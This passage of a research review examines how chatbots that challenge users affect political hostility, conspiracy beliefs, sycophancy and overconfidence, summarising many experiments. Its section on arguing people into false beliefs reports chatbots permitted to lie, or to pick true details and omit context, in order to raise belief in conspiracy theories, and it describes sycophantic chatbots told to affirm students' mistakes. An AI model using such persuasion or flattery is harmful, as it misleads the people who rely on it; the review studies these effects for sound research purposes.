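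Only the last experiment measured hostility. In it, 665 people read a message about gun control that opposed their own view, and were told it came from either Google's PaLM 2 model or an advocacy group. Those told it came from the AI rated the other side at 40.5 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 36.0 in the advocacy group condition. They also credited the other side with more positive traits. Tormala told Stanford University (2025) that people start "to consider the other side a bit more reasonable".

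The experiment does not quite show that a chatbot that challenges partisans reduces hostility. It had no comparison group that read no message, so the AI message may have made people feel warmer toward the other side, or the advocacy group's message may have made them feel colder. An advocacy group is also an unusually unwelcome messenger, because it exists to persuade and belongs to the opposing camp. An AI's advantage over a friend or neighbour might be much smaller. Participants also read only one message, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of a conversation.

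Zoizner (2025) found a less hopeful result for news. People judged stories attributed to AI as negatively as stories from outlets on the other side of politics, and were as unwilling to read them. This is compatible with the finding from Lu and colleagues, who gave all their participants the message to read, whereas Zoizner also measured whether people wanted to read a story. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people are less persuaded by a chatbot they believe is biased, so a chatbot that announces its party could also lose whatever advantage it gains from seeming impartial.

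There is better evidence that people would rather face an opponent played by an AI than a real one. Lira Luttges and colleagues asked 608 partisans to choose between talking about immigration for three minutes with an opponent from the other party, either human or AI, and thinking about their own death. They varied the time spent thinking about death until each person found the two options equally unpleasant. Talking to a human opponent was as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death, compared with 5.1 minutes for an AI opponent.

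### How this compares with contact between people

Conversations between human opponents also seem to reduce hostility most when they avoid disagreement. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) paired strangers from opposing parties for video calls. Pairs who described their perfect day to each other came to dislike the other party much less, but according to Lira Luttges and colleagues, pairs who discussed their political disagreements did not. As with Kim and colleagues' chatbots, the conversations that worked best were those in which people found something in common with an opponent.

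Lira Luttges and colleagues argue that AI changes this, because their participants discussed contested issues with an opponent and still warmed to the other party. People talking to a machine don't need to worry about being judged, so they may find it easier to take in what it says. But the two studies also gave people different tasks. The chatbot users tried to learn what the other party thinks, while the human pairs explained why they supported their own parties. Two people who interviewed each other might also get on better.

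Merely seeing opposing views can move people further from them. Bail and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, paid Twitter users to spend a month following an account that reposted messages from the other side. Republicans became more conservative. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but not by a statistically significant amount. The experiment measured policy views rather than feelings about the parties, so it does not show that hostility rose.

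It is also a poor guide to what a chatbot would do. The Twitter users saw posts from politicians and commentators addressing their own supporters, and the account could not respond to anything a user thought or said. The chatbots in the experiments described here replied to each person, mostly politely. A closer equivalent would be a chatbot that sent people partisan slogans every day, and the results for Hruschka and Appel's blunt chatbot give some reason to expect that such a chatbot would increase hostility.

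### What remains after the chat

Most of the reduction in hostility did not last. Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,627 of their participants again after at least four weeks and found no significant differences in affective polarisation. For the agreeing other-party chatbot, the estimated reduction had fallen from 5.3 points to 1.2, though a small effect could have lasted (the 95% confidence interval for the change in polarisation ran from about −3.4 to +1.0). After correction for testing many outcomes, the only remaining difference was that people who had talked to the disagreeing own-party chatbot still placed their own party about 4 points further from themselves.

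Much of the fading may happen within days. In a separate experiment with 1,104 Democrats, Lira Luttges and colleagues found that five minutes with a Republican chatbot raised warmth towards Republicans by 9.8 points compared with a chat about cats and dogs. A week later, the difference was 1.0 point and not statistically significant. They did find a small lasting effect, mainly among the strongest partisans, when they combined this experiment with the follow-up to their earlier one. The effect of Santoro and Broockman's video calls also faded, so the fading is not unique to chatbots.

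Regular conversations might make the effect last, but none of these studies tested that. A short-lived effect could still be useful if it led people to talk to a real opponent right afterwards. Lira Luttges and colleagues gave 1,069 partisans a choice between talking to a member of the other party for three minutes and reflecting on death for three minutes. Of those who had just talked to an other-party chatbot about immigration, 67% chose to talk to the other party's member, compared with 61% of those who had talked about cats and dogs.

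Whether a chatbot agrees or disagrees with someone may affect their next conversation with another person. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 students discussed whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. Each student first exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with a chatbot that opposed their arguments, reinforced them, or gave one argument for each side. They then discussed the same question by text with a person who, unknown to them, was working for the researchers. This person followed a script, disagreeing at first and gradually moving towards a consensus.

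After the chatbot conversation, 59% of the students in the opposing group had changed their stance, compared with 31% in the balanced group and 33% in the reinforcing group. The opposing group differed significantly from the balanced group. Its difference from the reinforcing group narrowly missed significance (p ≈ 0.056, calculated from the published counts), although the study's summary table lists it as significant. A third of the students changed their stance even after a chatbot agreed with everything they said, so many of them probably did not hold their opinions strongly. Partisans discussing abortion would be unlikely to change sides so readily.

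In the discussion with the human partner, members of the reinforcing group expressed agreement in 49% of the analysed rounds, compared with 39% in the balanced group and 31% in the opposing group. Explicit disagreement was rare in all three. The statistical test treated 502 rounds as separate observations even though they came from only 83 people, so the evidence for the difference in agreement is weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

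Song and colleagues' results raise the possibility that a chatbot that opposes people makes them readier to change their minds, while one that agrees with them makes them more pleasant to the next person who disagrees. But the researchers did not measure hostility, and because they scripted every discussion to end in agreement, they could not test whether preparing with one kind of chatbot made agreement more likely.

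## When does a challenge change a factual belief, and when is it dismissed?

Chatbots that challenged users moved their opinions on gun control by about two points out of 100, while chatbots have moved factual beliefs several times as far. The belief that NASA faked the moon landing can be wrong in a way that support for gun control cannot, so a chatbot can present evidence against the belief itself.

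### How a debunking dialogue works

Most of the successes come from debunking dialogues, in which a chatbot tries to talk someone out of a false belief by answering that person's own reasons for holding it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand introduced the method in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They suspected that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy theories had failed because they were too general. Believers often know more about a theory than the sceptics who argue with them. Two people can also believe the same theory for different reasons, so a standard leaflet may never mention the evidence that convinces a particular reader.

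Suppose a participant believes that the US government arranged the attacks of 11 September 2001, and argues that burning jet fuel cannot melt steel. A language model condenses the belief into one sentence, and the participant rates their confidence that it is true from 0 to 100. The chatbot, GPT-4 Turbo, receives the participant's explanation and rating, and an instruction to persuade them to give up the belief. It might reply that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point, so the fires did not need to melt it. The participant answers, and after three rounds, which took about eight minutes on average, they rate the same sentence again. People in the control condition have a similar chat about an unrelated subject.

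In the original paper's two main experiments, believers' confidence fell by 16.8 and 12.3 points more after the debunking dialogue than in the control condition. In the first experiment, 27% of those who had the dialogue ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The dialogue group's confidence had not measurably recovered two months later, whereas the gains in warmth towards political opponents mostly disappeared within weeks. After Costello, Pennycook and Rand corrected their data in September 2026, the main analyses included 2,044 people and the average fall was still about 20% of the starting level.

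The model seems to have persuaded people mostly with accurate claims. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the claims they checked as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

### Does the AI label help or hurt?

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether people accept a chatbot's corrections only because they think a machine is impartial. All 955 participants talked to GPT-4o, but the researchers told some that it was an AI and others that it was an expert. The label made no significant difference to how much participants' beliefs changed. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on average, and confidence in other beliefs that experts reject, such as pseudoscientific claims, fell by 5. Both figures compare ratings before and after the chat, without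 a control group.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) expected a chatbot to reduce conspiracy beliefs more when it was labelled as an AI, but it reduced them less. They recruited people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, and 554 of them discussed either a conspiracy theory they believed about the pandemic or, in the control condition, their experiences with the fire department. Everyone talked to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but one group thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Compared with the control condition, confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.9 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points when they thought it was a person.

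Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from the earlier one. People may care more about who is speaking when the subject is their own health, and they may have grown warier of chatbots since Boissin and colleagues collected their data. The label was also vaguer in the earlier experiment. Only 45% of the people who thought they were talking to an "expert" clearly described that expert as human afterwards, and 21% suspected an AI.

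The way Ballot and colleagues selected their final sample probably explains some of the difference too. They removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, all of them from the human-label group. Suspicious people may be harder to persuade, and similar people stayed in the AI-label group. By a rough calculation from the published averages and group sizes, including those 87 people would shrink the gap between the labels from about 6 points to 4 if they had changed their minds as much as the AI-label group did, and to less than 2 if they had not changed their minds at all.

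An AI label may therefore make a chatbot somewhat less persuasive on subjects where people already distrust official advice, but the labelled chatbot still reduced belief in both experiments. Neither experiment supports the idea that chatbots persuade because people see them as impartial machines. Lu and colleagues found that an AI label had an advantage over an advocacy group, but not over a student or an expert.

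### What happens after a warning about political bias

In politics, people may suspect that a chatbot favours the other party. Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison tested the effect of this suspicion in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for instance that rent control improves the supply and quality of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants rated their agreement with one of these beliefs from 0 to 4, then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4.1. The researchers told the model to argue for the economists' consensus as persuasively as it could without making anything up.

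What participants saw just before the conversation depended on which of four groups they were in:

- a blank waiting screen
- a general caution that AI systems can be biased
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's views
- a stronger version of that warning, with details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT

The details about Altman were true but selective. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw a picture of him with Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw a picture of him with Trump.

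Agreement with the false belief fell by 1.20 points after the blank screen, 0.93 after the milder partisan warning and 0.86 after the stronger one. The stronger warning reduced the change by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and the milder one by 23%. Both partisan warnings also differed significantly from the general caution, so the suggestion that ChatGPT favoured the other side reduced the change beyond any effect of a reminder that AI can be wrong. Among people who had agreed strongly with the false belief, 34% abandoned it entirely after the blank screen, compared with 22% after the stronger warning.

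The researchers randomised the warning, but everyone had the conversation. The 28% is therefore a good estimate of the warning's effect, but the conversation may have caused less than the full 1.20-point fall. People entered the study because they had just agreed with a false statement. Answers to survey questions fluctuate, so some people would have agreed less the second time anyway. If fluctuation accounted for 0.2 of the 1.20 points, the conversation lowered agreement by 1.0 point, and the stronger warning removed about a third of that effect.

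DiGiuseppe and Robison also examined what the warned participants wrote. They had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative and, in a separate task, which was more dismissive. About 60 comparisons per transcript gave each participant a score on both. Participants who received the stronger warning wrote more and were more argumentative than those who did not, but they were not measurably more dismissive.

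A company that judged its chatbot by how much users wrote back could therefore mistake resistance for interest. The warned participants were also less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again, so suspecting bias may weaken the first challenge and also deter people from later ones.

### Does disagreement itself make a chatbot look biased?

The researchers told participants in that study about the bias, but people may also infer it from the conversation. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and challenging ones as highly biased, although both had been instructed to take a side. People apparently notice a slant more easily when it runs against their own views. If so, a chatbot that challenges users will look biased even when its arguments are fair.

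Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found no such difference. Their chatbots argued either for or against a conspiracy theory, and participants rated both as about equally unbiased. But these participants had picked a theory they were unsure about, with confidence averaging 55 out of 100 at the start, so neither chatbot contradicted a firm belief. The two results are consistent if people suspect bias mainly when a chatbot contradicts a belief they already hold firmly.

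Ballot and colleagues found that participants saw the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and that those who saw their partner as more neutral changed their minds more. But they asked about neutrality after the conversation, when people who had come round to the other view had good reason to call their partner fair. This makes it hard to tell whether perceived bias causes people to dismiss a challenge or results from dismissing it.

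The randomised warnings avoid this problem because they came before the conversation. They show that suspicion of bias reduces belief change but cannot explain a complete failure to persuade, since people who received the stronger warning still changed their beliefs by about three-quarters as much as those who received none.

### Arguing back, and becoming more certain

DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts suggest that suspicion has its effect by making people argue. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary how much people argued, and people who were never going to change their minds might argue more for that reason. Ballot and colleagues asked participants whether they had looked for flaws in what their partner wrote. The two label groups' answers did not differ significantly, although one group changed its mind nearly twice as much as the other. Tomaino's experiments provide better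 evidence that arguing matters, because an AI lost some of its advantage over a human when participants had a reason to argue with it.

In *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger* (2002), the psychologists Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty found that people who resist a persuasive message can end up more certain of their original view. This happened when people believed they had withstood a strong attack, which they took as a sign that their view was sound. Those who thought the attack was weak had no reason to draw that conclusion.

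A chatbot that introduces its reply as the best case against the user's view could therefore do harm if the user is unconvinced. Someone who is 80% sure that vaccines cause autism might become 90% sure after reading what they take to be the best counterarguments and finding an answer to each.

Debunking experiments are poorly suited to detecting people who become surer of a belief after it is challenged, because they usually report average changes. An average fall of 10 points could include some people who became surer. The experiments also typically ask how confident someone is that a statement is true, which combines the belief and the certainty in one number. Rathje and colleagues report that average certainty in political opinions fell, which is some evidence that most people do not respond to a chatbot in the way Tormala and Petty described, although a minority still could.

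### When identity or values are at stake

Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked participants how important their conspiracy theory was to their understanding of the world. Among those who gave the highest rating, confidence in the theory fell by 5.8 points more than in the control condition (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4, in the original analysis). This is much less than the overall effect, and the interval is wide, but the dialogue does seem to have weakened the belief of some of them. Facts should do little to change the minds of the people most attached to a theory if, as psychologists have often argued, conspiracy theories meet needs such as a sense of control or of belonging to a group.

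Political identity seems to matter less than one might expect. In the original analysis, belief that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election fell by 10.6 points. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant evidence that warnings had more effect on strong partisans or on people who particularly distrusted the other party. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reports that short dialogues reduced belief even in antisemitic conspiracy theories, which can be deeply tied to people's religious, ethnic and political identities.

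In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans discussed defence spending with a chatbot that argued for more, argued for less or stayed neutral. Both persuasive chatbots used accurate information but appealed to values such as fiscal responsibility. Participants rated their preferred level of spending from 1 to 8 before and after the conversation. The researchers conclude that people with more extreme views may become entrenched when a chatbot opposes them, and that such backfire effects may be more common in these conversations than in research on factual corrections.

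Their data give little support for this. They count the pro-spending chatbot as having backfired with 32 of the 62 liberals who talked to it, but those 32 did not change their rating. Only 7 of the 62 (11%) moved towards lower spending, compared with 9 of the 68 liberals (13%) who talked to the neutral chatbot. The other 23 moved towards higher spending, as the pro-spending chatbot had argued for. However, many liberals had started near the bottom of the scale and had little or no room to go lower.

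The evidence for conservatives is only slightly better. After talking to the chatbot that argued for cuts, 12 of 35 wanted more spending than before, compared with 9 of 35 after the neutral chatbot. A difference of three people could easily be due to chance. The comparison also groups people who called themselves slightly conservative with those who called themselves extremely conservative, so it does not test whether extreme views make entrenchment more likely.

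The study's transcripts are still a useful source of ideas to test. Some participants stated their original position more forcefully after the chat but gave the same spending rating, so the rating alone would not show the change. Some conservatives also became angry with the neutral chatbot, apparently because it did not take their side. Wise and colleagues call the study exploratory. A proper test would need a larger sample, a separate measure of certainty and a definition of backfire that excludes people who only keep their original position.

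### When the challenge contains no new fact

A chatbot may also fail because it tells people nothing new. In *Just the facts*, a 2025 follow-up to the first debunking study, 1,297 people each had one of eight versions of the conversation. Some of the same researchers later wrote that the main lesson of these variations was that relevant facts and evidence make the dialogues work. This agrees with what Rathje and colleagues concluded about political opinions.

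Facts are scarce just after a shocking event, which is when many conspiracy theories start. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran debunking dialogues within days of two events: the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The main analyses covered people who held a conspiratorial view of the event, 472 in the Trump study and 1,042 in the Kirk study. Compared with a control chat about cats and dogs, the dialogues lowered people's confidence in their own theory by 7.0 and 7.5 points, respectively. These effects are about half the size of the one in the first debunking study, but almost nobody knew anything about the Trump gunman's motives at the time.

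With so little evidence to use, the chatbot relied less on facts and logic in the Trump conversations than in dialogues about older conspiracy theories. It relied more on asking questions, recommending reliable sources and pointing out how much was still unknown. A challenge can apparently work without much new information if the believer has no good evidence either. But the chatbot chose its own tactics, so the experiment cannot show which of them worked. Beliefs that are only a few days old may also be easier to change than ones people have defended for years.

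A third group in each experiment read a list of 15 checked facts about the event. The published differences imply that the list lowered confidence by only about one point more than the chat about pets did. To lower confidence much, facts therefore seem to need some connection to the reader's own reasons for the belief. By contrast, in the immigration experiment in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, a fixed text did about as well as a chatbot. This may be because people give similar reasons for their views on immigration, so one text can answer many of them, while believers in a conspiracy may each rely on a different clue.

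In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the model wrongly told participants that he had not been murdered. Excluding those conversations did not materially change the immediate effects.

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that challenges sometimes fail because the chatbot avoids the user's reasons. In the experiment, people in the UK talked aloud to GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. This is a question of opinion that no fact could settle, but the recordings show how the chatbot handled disagreement. The researchers told one version to maintain that feminism has not gone far enough and another to maintain that it has gone too far, but told neither to persuade. A control group recorded their views without talking to a chatbot. Across the 616 participants, the first version moved opinions by 0.96 points on a scale from 0 to 10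 compared with the control group, and the second moved them by 0.38 points in the opposite direction.

The less persuasive version hedged more, changed the subject more often, and introduced evidence in 88% of conversations, compared with 98% for the more persuasive one. The biggest difference was in how often they addressed the reasons of people who disagreed with them. The more persuasive version did this for 83% of these people, and the less persuasive one for only 25%. Both flattered users in nearly every conversation, and flattery was not associated with how much people changed their minds.

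The two versions defended different positions, and one may be easier to defend, so these comparisons do not prove that evasiveness made the second version weaker. With the more persuasive version, people who had disagreed at the start moved further than people who had agreed, perhaps partly because they had further to go. This is evidence against the idea that people only move towards views they already share.

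People can also dismiss a challenge by leaving. In the Trump experiment, 32 people in the debunking group quit before the end, compared with 3 in the group that discussed pets, which was about half the size. The researchers counted those who left as unchanged, so the reported effects allow for them. But participants were paid to stay. At home, people can close the window or ask a more agreeable chatbot, and none of these experiments measured how many would.

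### Arguing people into false beliefs

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can talk people into a conspiracy theory as well as out of one. They asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against it. The researchers allowed the model to lie, except in one experiment where they told it to use only accurate claims. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories as false.

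The table shows the average change in confidence, in points out of 100, from before the conversation to after it.

| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
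| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The experiments had no control group that discussed another topic, but earlier studies with this method found almost no change in such groups. GPT-5.2, the other model in the last experiment, mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them. Confidence in the theories fell by 14.0 points among people whose chatbot was supposed to raise it.

Changing someone's mind therefore does not show that a chatbot has made them better informed. Participants could not easily check a dozen factual claims during a conversation. In the first experiment, they rated the chatbot that argued for the theory as offering stronger arguments and more new information than the one that argued against it. Both chatbots added to what people knew or thought they knew, so debunking may depend on statements that sound factual, whether or not they are true.

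Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and left it about as effective at debunking them. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model refused to argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it still raised users' confidence in it, largely by selecting true details and omitting the context that would explain them.

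Some results suggested that the truth has an advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points against it, while 7% of those who heard the case for it moved that far in its favour. In the last experiment, people were also much more willing to write and share a social media post against a conspiracy theory after a debunking chat than one in favour after a chat that argued for it.

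The false beliefs were easy to correct too. After the first experiment, the researchers told people who had heard the case for a theory that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their confidence in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But these people were corrected straight away by researchers who knew what the chatbot had told them, while someone misled by a chatbot in private would first have to notice the problem.

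## Does challenge reduce overconfidence?

A chatbot that makes people less sure of a belief helps them only if they were overconfident, and researchers can check whether they were only on tasks with a right answer.

### How true examples can create false confidence

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths argue that a chatbot can make people overconfident using only true examples, even if those people reason perfectly well. Their argument uses Bayes' rule, the formula for how much evidence should change a belief. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another to the extent that it is more likely to appear if the first is true than if the second is.

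Suppose a user sees the numbers 2-4-6 and tries to work out the rule behind them. The true rule allows any three even numbers. The user has a narrower rule in mind, even numbers that go up in twos, which for simplicity we assume covers a tenth as many cases. The user initially thinks the broad rule is nine times as likely, which gives the narrow rule odds of 1 to 9, or a 10% probability.

The user mentions the narrow rule, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12 as another example. If the user assumes that the chatbot picked it at random from everything the true rule allows, this is strong evidence. The narrow rule has only a tenth as many cases to pick from, so each of them is ten times as likely to come up if that rule is true. Every example that fits therefore multiplies the odds by 10:

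- before any example: 1 to 9, or 10%
- after one example: 10 to 9, or 53%
- after two examples: 100 to 9, or 92%

The user is now 92% sure of a false rule. But the chatbot chose both examples because they fitted the user's idea, and it would have found such examples whichever rule was true. The examples therefore gave no evidence for the idea, and a user who knew how the chatbot chose them would have stayed at 10%. One case outside the narrow rule, such as 2-8-14, would have ruled it out.

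Batista and Griffiths also prove that such a chatbot does not bring a group of users closer to the truth on average. Imagine 100 users with the starting beliefs described above, of whom 10 suggest the narrow rule and 90 the broad one. The chatbot shows each user one example that fits their own suggestion. The 10 who suggested the narrow rule all see an example that fits it and, by chance, so do 9 of the other 90. These 19 become 53% sure of the narrow rule. The other 81 see an example that rules it out, so their confidence in it drops to zero. Average confidence in the narrow rule is still 10%, although nearly everyone is more certain of something than before.

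### The rule-discovery experiment

To test the argument, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people for a version of this number game, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then showed them a new sequence, and they guessed and rated again. After one more sequence, they gave a final guess and rating. The true rule was that all three numbers must be even.

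Five groups each used a different chatbot. The table shows how many people in each group found the rule and how much their confidence changed between the first guess and the last.

| Chatbot | Sequences it showed | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the person had guessed | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | Even numbers that broke the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
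| Sycophantic | No instruction about sequences, but told to praise the person's thinking | 11.8% | not stated |
| Confirming | Even numbers that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | No instruction about sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot had much the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Adding an instruction to praise people did not make them less likely to find the rule, which suggests that the harm came from the choice of examples, as it came from one-sided facts in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues.

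Fewer than half as many people found the rule with disconfirming examples as with unbiased ones. If the groups were of equal size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 4 to 27 percentage points. It is unclear whether disconfirming examples did better than confirming ones, as the difference was 5.7 points, with an interval from −2.9 to 14.5. The disconfirming chatbot did better than the default one by 8.2 points, but this was significant only in a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction.

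The random examples probably worked better because they ruled out more ideas at once. If someone guesses "numbers that go up by two", the sequence 2-8-14 rules that out but still fits "evenly spaced numbers that go up". A random sequence such as 40-12-86 rules out both.

Batista and Griffiths report changes in confidence rather than final levels, but the changes put limits on the levels. Confidence in the random group fell by 56.8 points, so it must have started at about 57 or higher. In the confirming group it rose by 9.5 points, so it cannot have started above 90.5. If all the groups were about equally confident at the start, as random assignment should ensure, these were their final levels:

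- The default group was at least 62% confident on average, although only 5.9% had found the rule.
- The disconfirming group was between 36% and 70% confident, with 14.1% right, so it was still overconfident by at least 22 points.
- The random group was at most 34% confident, with 29.5% right, so it had little overconfidence left and may have become underconfident.

These limits are approximate, partly because 16% of the random group gave no final rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group. Even so, challenging people's guesses seems to have reduced overconfidence without removing it, and examples unrelated to their guesses reduced it further.

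The game suits the Bayesian argument unusually well because people tend to start with a guess narrower than the true rule. The stakes are also low, and the chatbot only gives examples, whereas a chatbot that gives advice can also tell people things they did not know.

### Why slanted advice can still improve decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann tested advice on a much wider range of problems. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to divide $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, or how much tax a person with a given income would owe. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without a chat or after a few minutes with a chatbot, which was either a default version or a more sycophantic one that tried to make them feel confident in their leaning.

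Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The default chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, even though it raised more arguments for each person's leaning than against it. Both sides moved by about the same amount. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

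On tasks with a correct answer, the default chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chat. It also made people more confident in their decisions, both on these tasks and on tasks that depended on personal preference. Errors and confidence were reported on different scales, so the published results do not show whether confidence rose by more than the improvement justified.

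Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned useful information from the chatbot and allowed for its bias. Someone who expects a chatbot to favour their side will give its support little weight, and may take less support than usual as a sign that they are wrong. If so, sycophancy misleads people only when it is stronger than they expect. The more sycophantic chatbot raised the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77%, and most of the narrowing disappeared. People who used AI at least weekly also converged more than less frequent users. This fits the idea that users learn from experience to discount agreement, but frequent users may differ in other ways too.

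The conversations fit the idea that information mattered. Choices converged more when a larger share of the chatbot's arguments opposed the person's leaning and when it stated more facts. (One sentence in the paper reports the opposite result for opposing arguments, but the introduction and regression tables support the result given here.) On tasks with a correct answer, choices also converged more when the chatbot mentioned a number close to that answer. What people write affects how a chatbot replies, so Conlon and Schwardmann also examined its first replies to standard opening messages. Choices converged less on tasks where these replies were more one-sided.

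However, opposing arguments did not seem to influence people more than supporting ones. This counts against the idea that slanted advice makes people more moderate because they already know their own side's arguments. Longer conversations and more questions from the chatbot were not associated with more convergence either, so extra time to think is an unlikely explanation. All of these comparisons are correlational except the one between the two chatbots.

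These findings conflict less with the number game than they first appear to. The Bayesian calculation assumes that users take the chatbot's examples at face value, but Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that many don't. Their default chatbot also gave users useful information, since more than a third of its arguments went against them and it sometimes supplied the right answer. The more sycophantic chatbot did create some unwarranted certainty. Compared with no chat, it moved opposite-leaning people 0.12 standard deviations further apart in how sure they were of their own direction, although their choices did not move apart.

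### Correcting confidence or merely lowering it

Average overconfidence can fall without anyone becoming a better judge of their own beliefs. Suppose 100 people are each 90% sure of an answer and 60 of them are right, so the group is overconfident by 30 points. One chatbot challenges everyone, and they all drop to 70%. Another leaves the 60 who are right at 90% and lowers the 40 who are wrong to 40%. Average confidence is 70% in both cases, so overconfidence falls to 10 points. But only the second chatbot leaves the people who are right more confident than the people who are wrong.

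The Brier score captures this difference. It is the average squared gap between the probability a person states and the outcome, which counts as 1 if they are right and 0 if they are wrong:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the example, the group starts at 0.33. Lowering everyone's confidence equally brings the score to 0.25, while lowering it only for those who are wrong brings it to 0.07.

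The disconfirming chatbot in the number game seems to have made people less confident whether they were right or wrong. Confidence fell by an average of 20.6 points across the whole group, but by 15.8 points among participants who never found the rule. Those who did find it must therefore have lost more, roughly 50 points, though this estimate rests on only about 14 people. They had some reason for doubt because the chatbot had just disproved their earlier guesses, but they ended up much less sure of the right answer than they had been of their first guess.

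A chatbot can do better if it has information about when the user is wrong. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, one with help from a sycophantic chatbot and the other with help from a less sycophantic one. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1. In the background, another model with access to the solutions identified the student's mistaken ideas for the chatbot. The sycophantic version was instructed to agree with them anyway. The other had no instruction about whether to agree, and usually corrected the mistake.

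Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the program's predictions with the less sycophantic chatbot, but only 5% with the sycophantic one, which was not distinguishable from no improvement. Before and after each task, they also rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Bo and colleagues scored these ratings so that students gained points for being sure and right, and lost points for being sure and wrong.

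Students' scores rose significantly after the less sycophantic chatbot but not after the sycophantic one. The gain was significant for beliefs that had been wrong, while confidence in beliefs that had been right did not change significantly with either chatbot. This resembles the selective correction in the example above, although an experiment with 24 students could have missed a modest loss of confidence in correct beliefs. The number of statements students got right did not differ significantly between the chatbots, so the benefit was mainly in how strongly they held their beliefs.

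Correction did not always work. One student thought that a model with only six input features could not overfit, that is, learn patterns in its training data that do not hold elsewhere. The less sycophantic chatbot correctly said that it could. The student ignored this advice and later rated the chatbot as less reliable for giving it.

Most of the students did not notice the sycophancy. When the researchers asked whether the chatbots had differed, 17 of the 24 either saw no difference or described one unrelated to agreement, and several blamed their own questions for the worse results. Since 15 of the students used chatbots every day, this is some evidence against the idea that users allow for a chatbot's slant. But sycophancy did less harm to the beliefs of students who used chatbots more, as Conlon and Schwardmann would predict. People may discount a chatbot's agreement out of habit without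 being able to say that they do.

### Arguing the opposite case

Ordinary chatbots often do not know whether a user is right, but they can argue the other side regardless, as a devil's advocate does. The idea has roots in research on people, in particular *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), which proposed that several biases arise because people fail to think about possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. The researchers tested prompts to consider the opposite when people weighed new evidence on social issues and when they tested their impressions of someone's personality.

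*Reasons for Confidence* proposed that people become overconfident when they rely more on reasons for their chosen answer than on reasons against it, and that writing down the evidence before answering should help. In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) focused more on missing information. They asked people to list their thoughts while answering trivia questions, and found that those who thought more about what they did not know were less overconfident.

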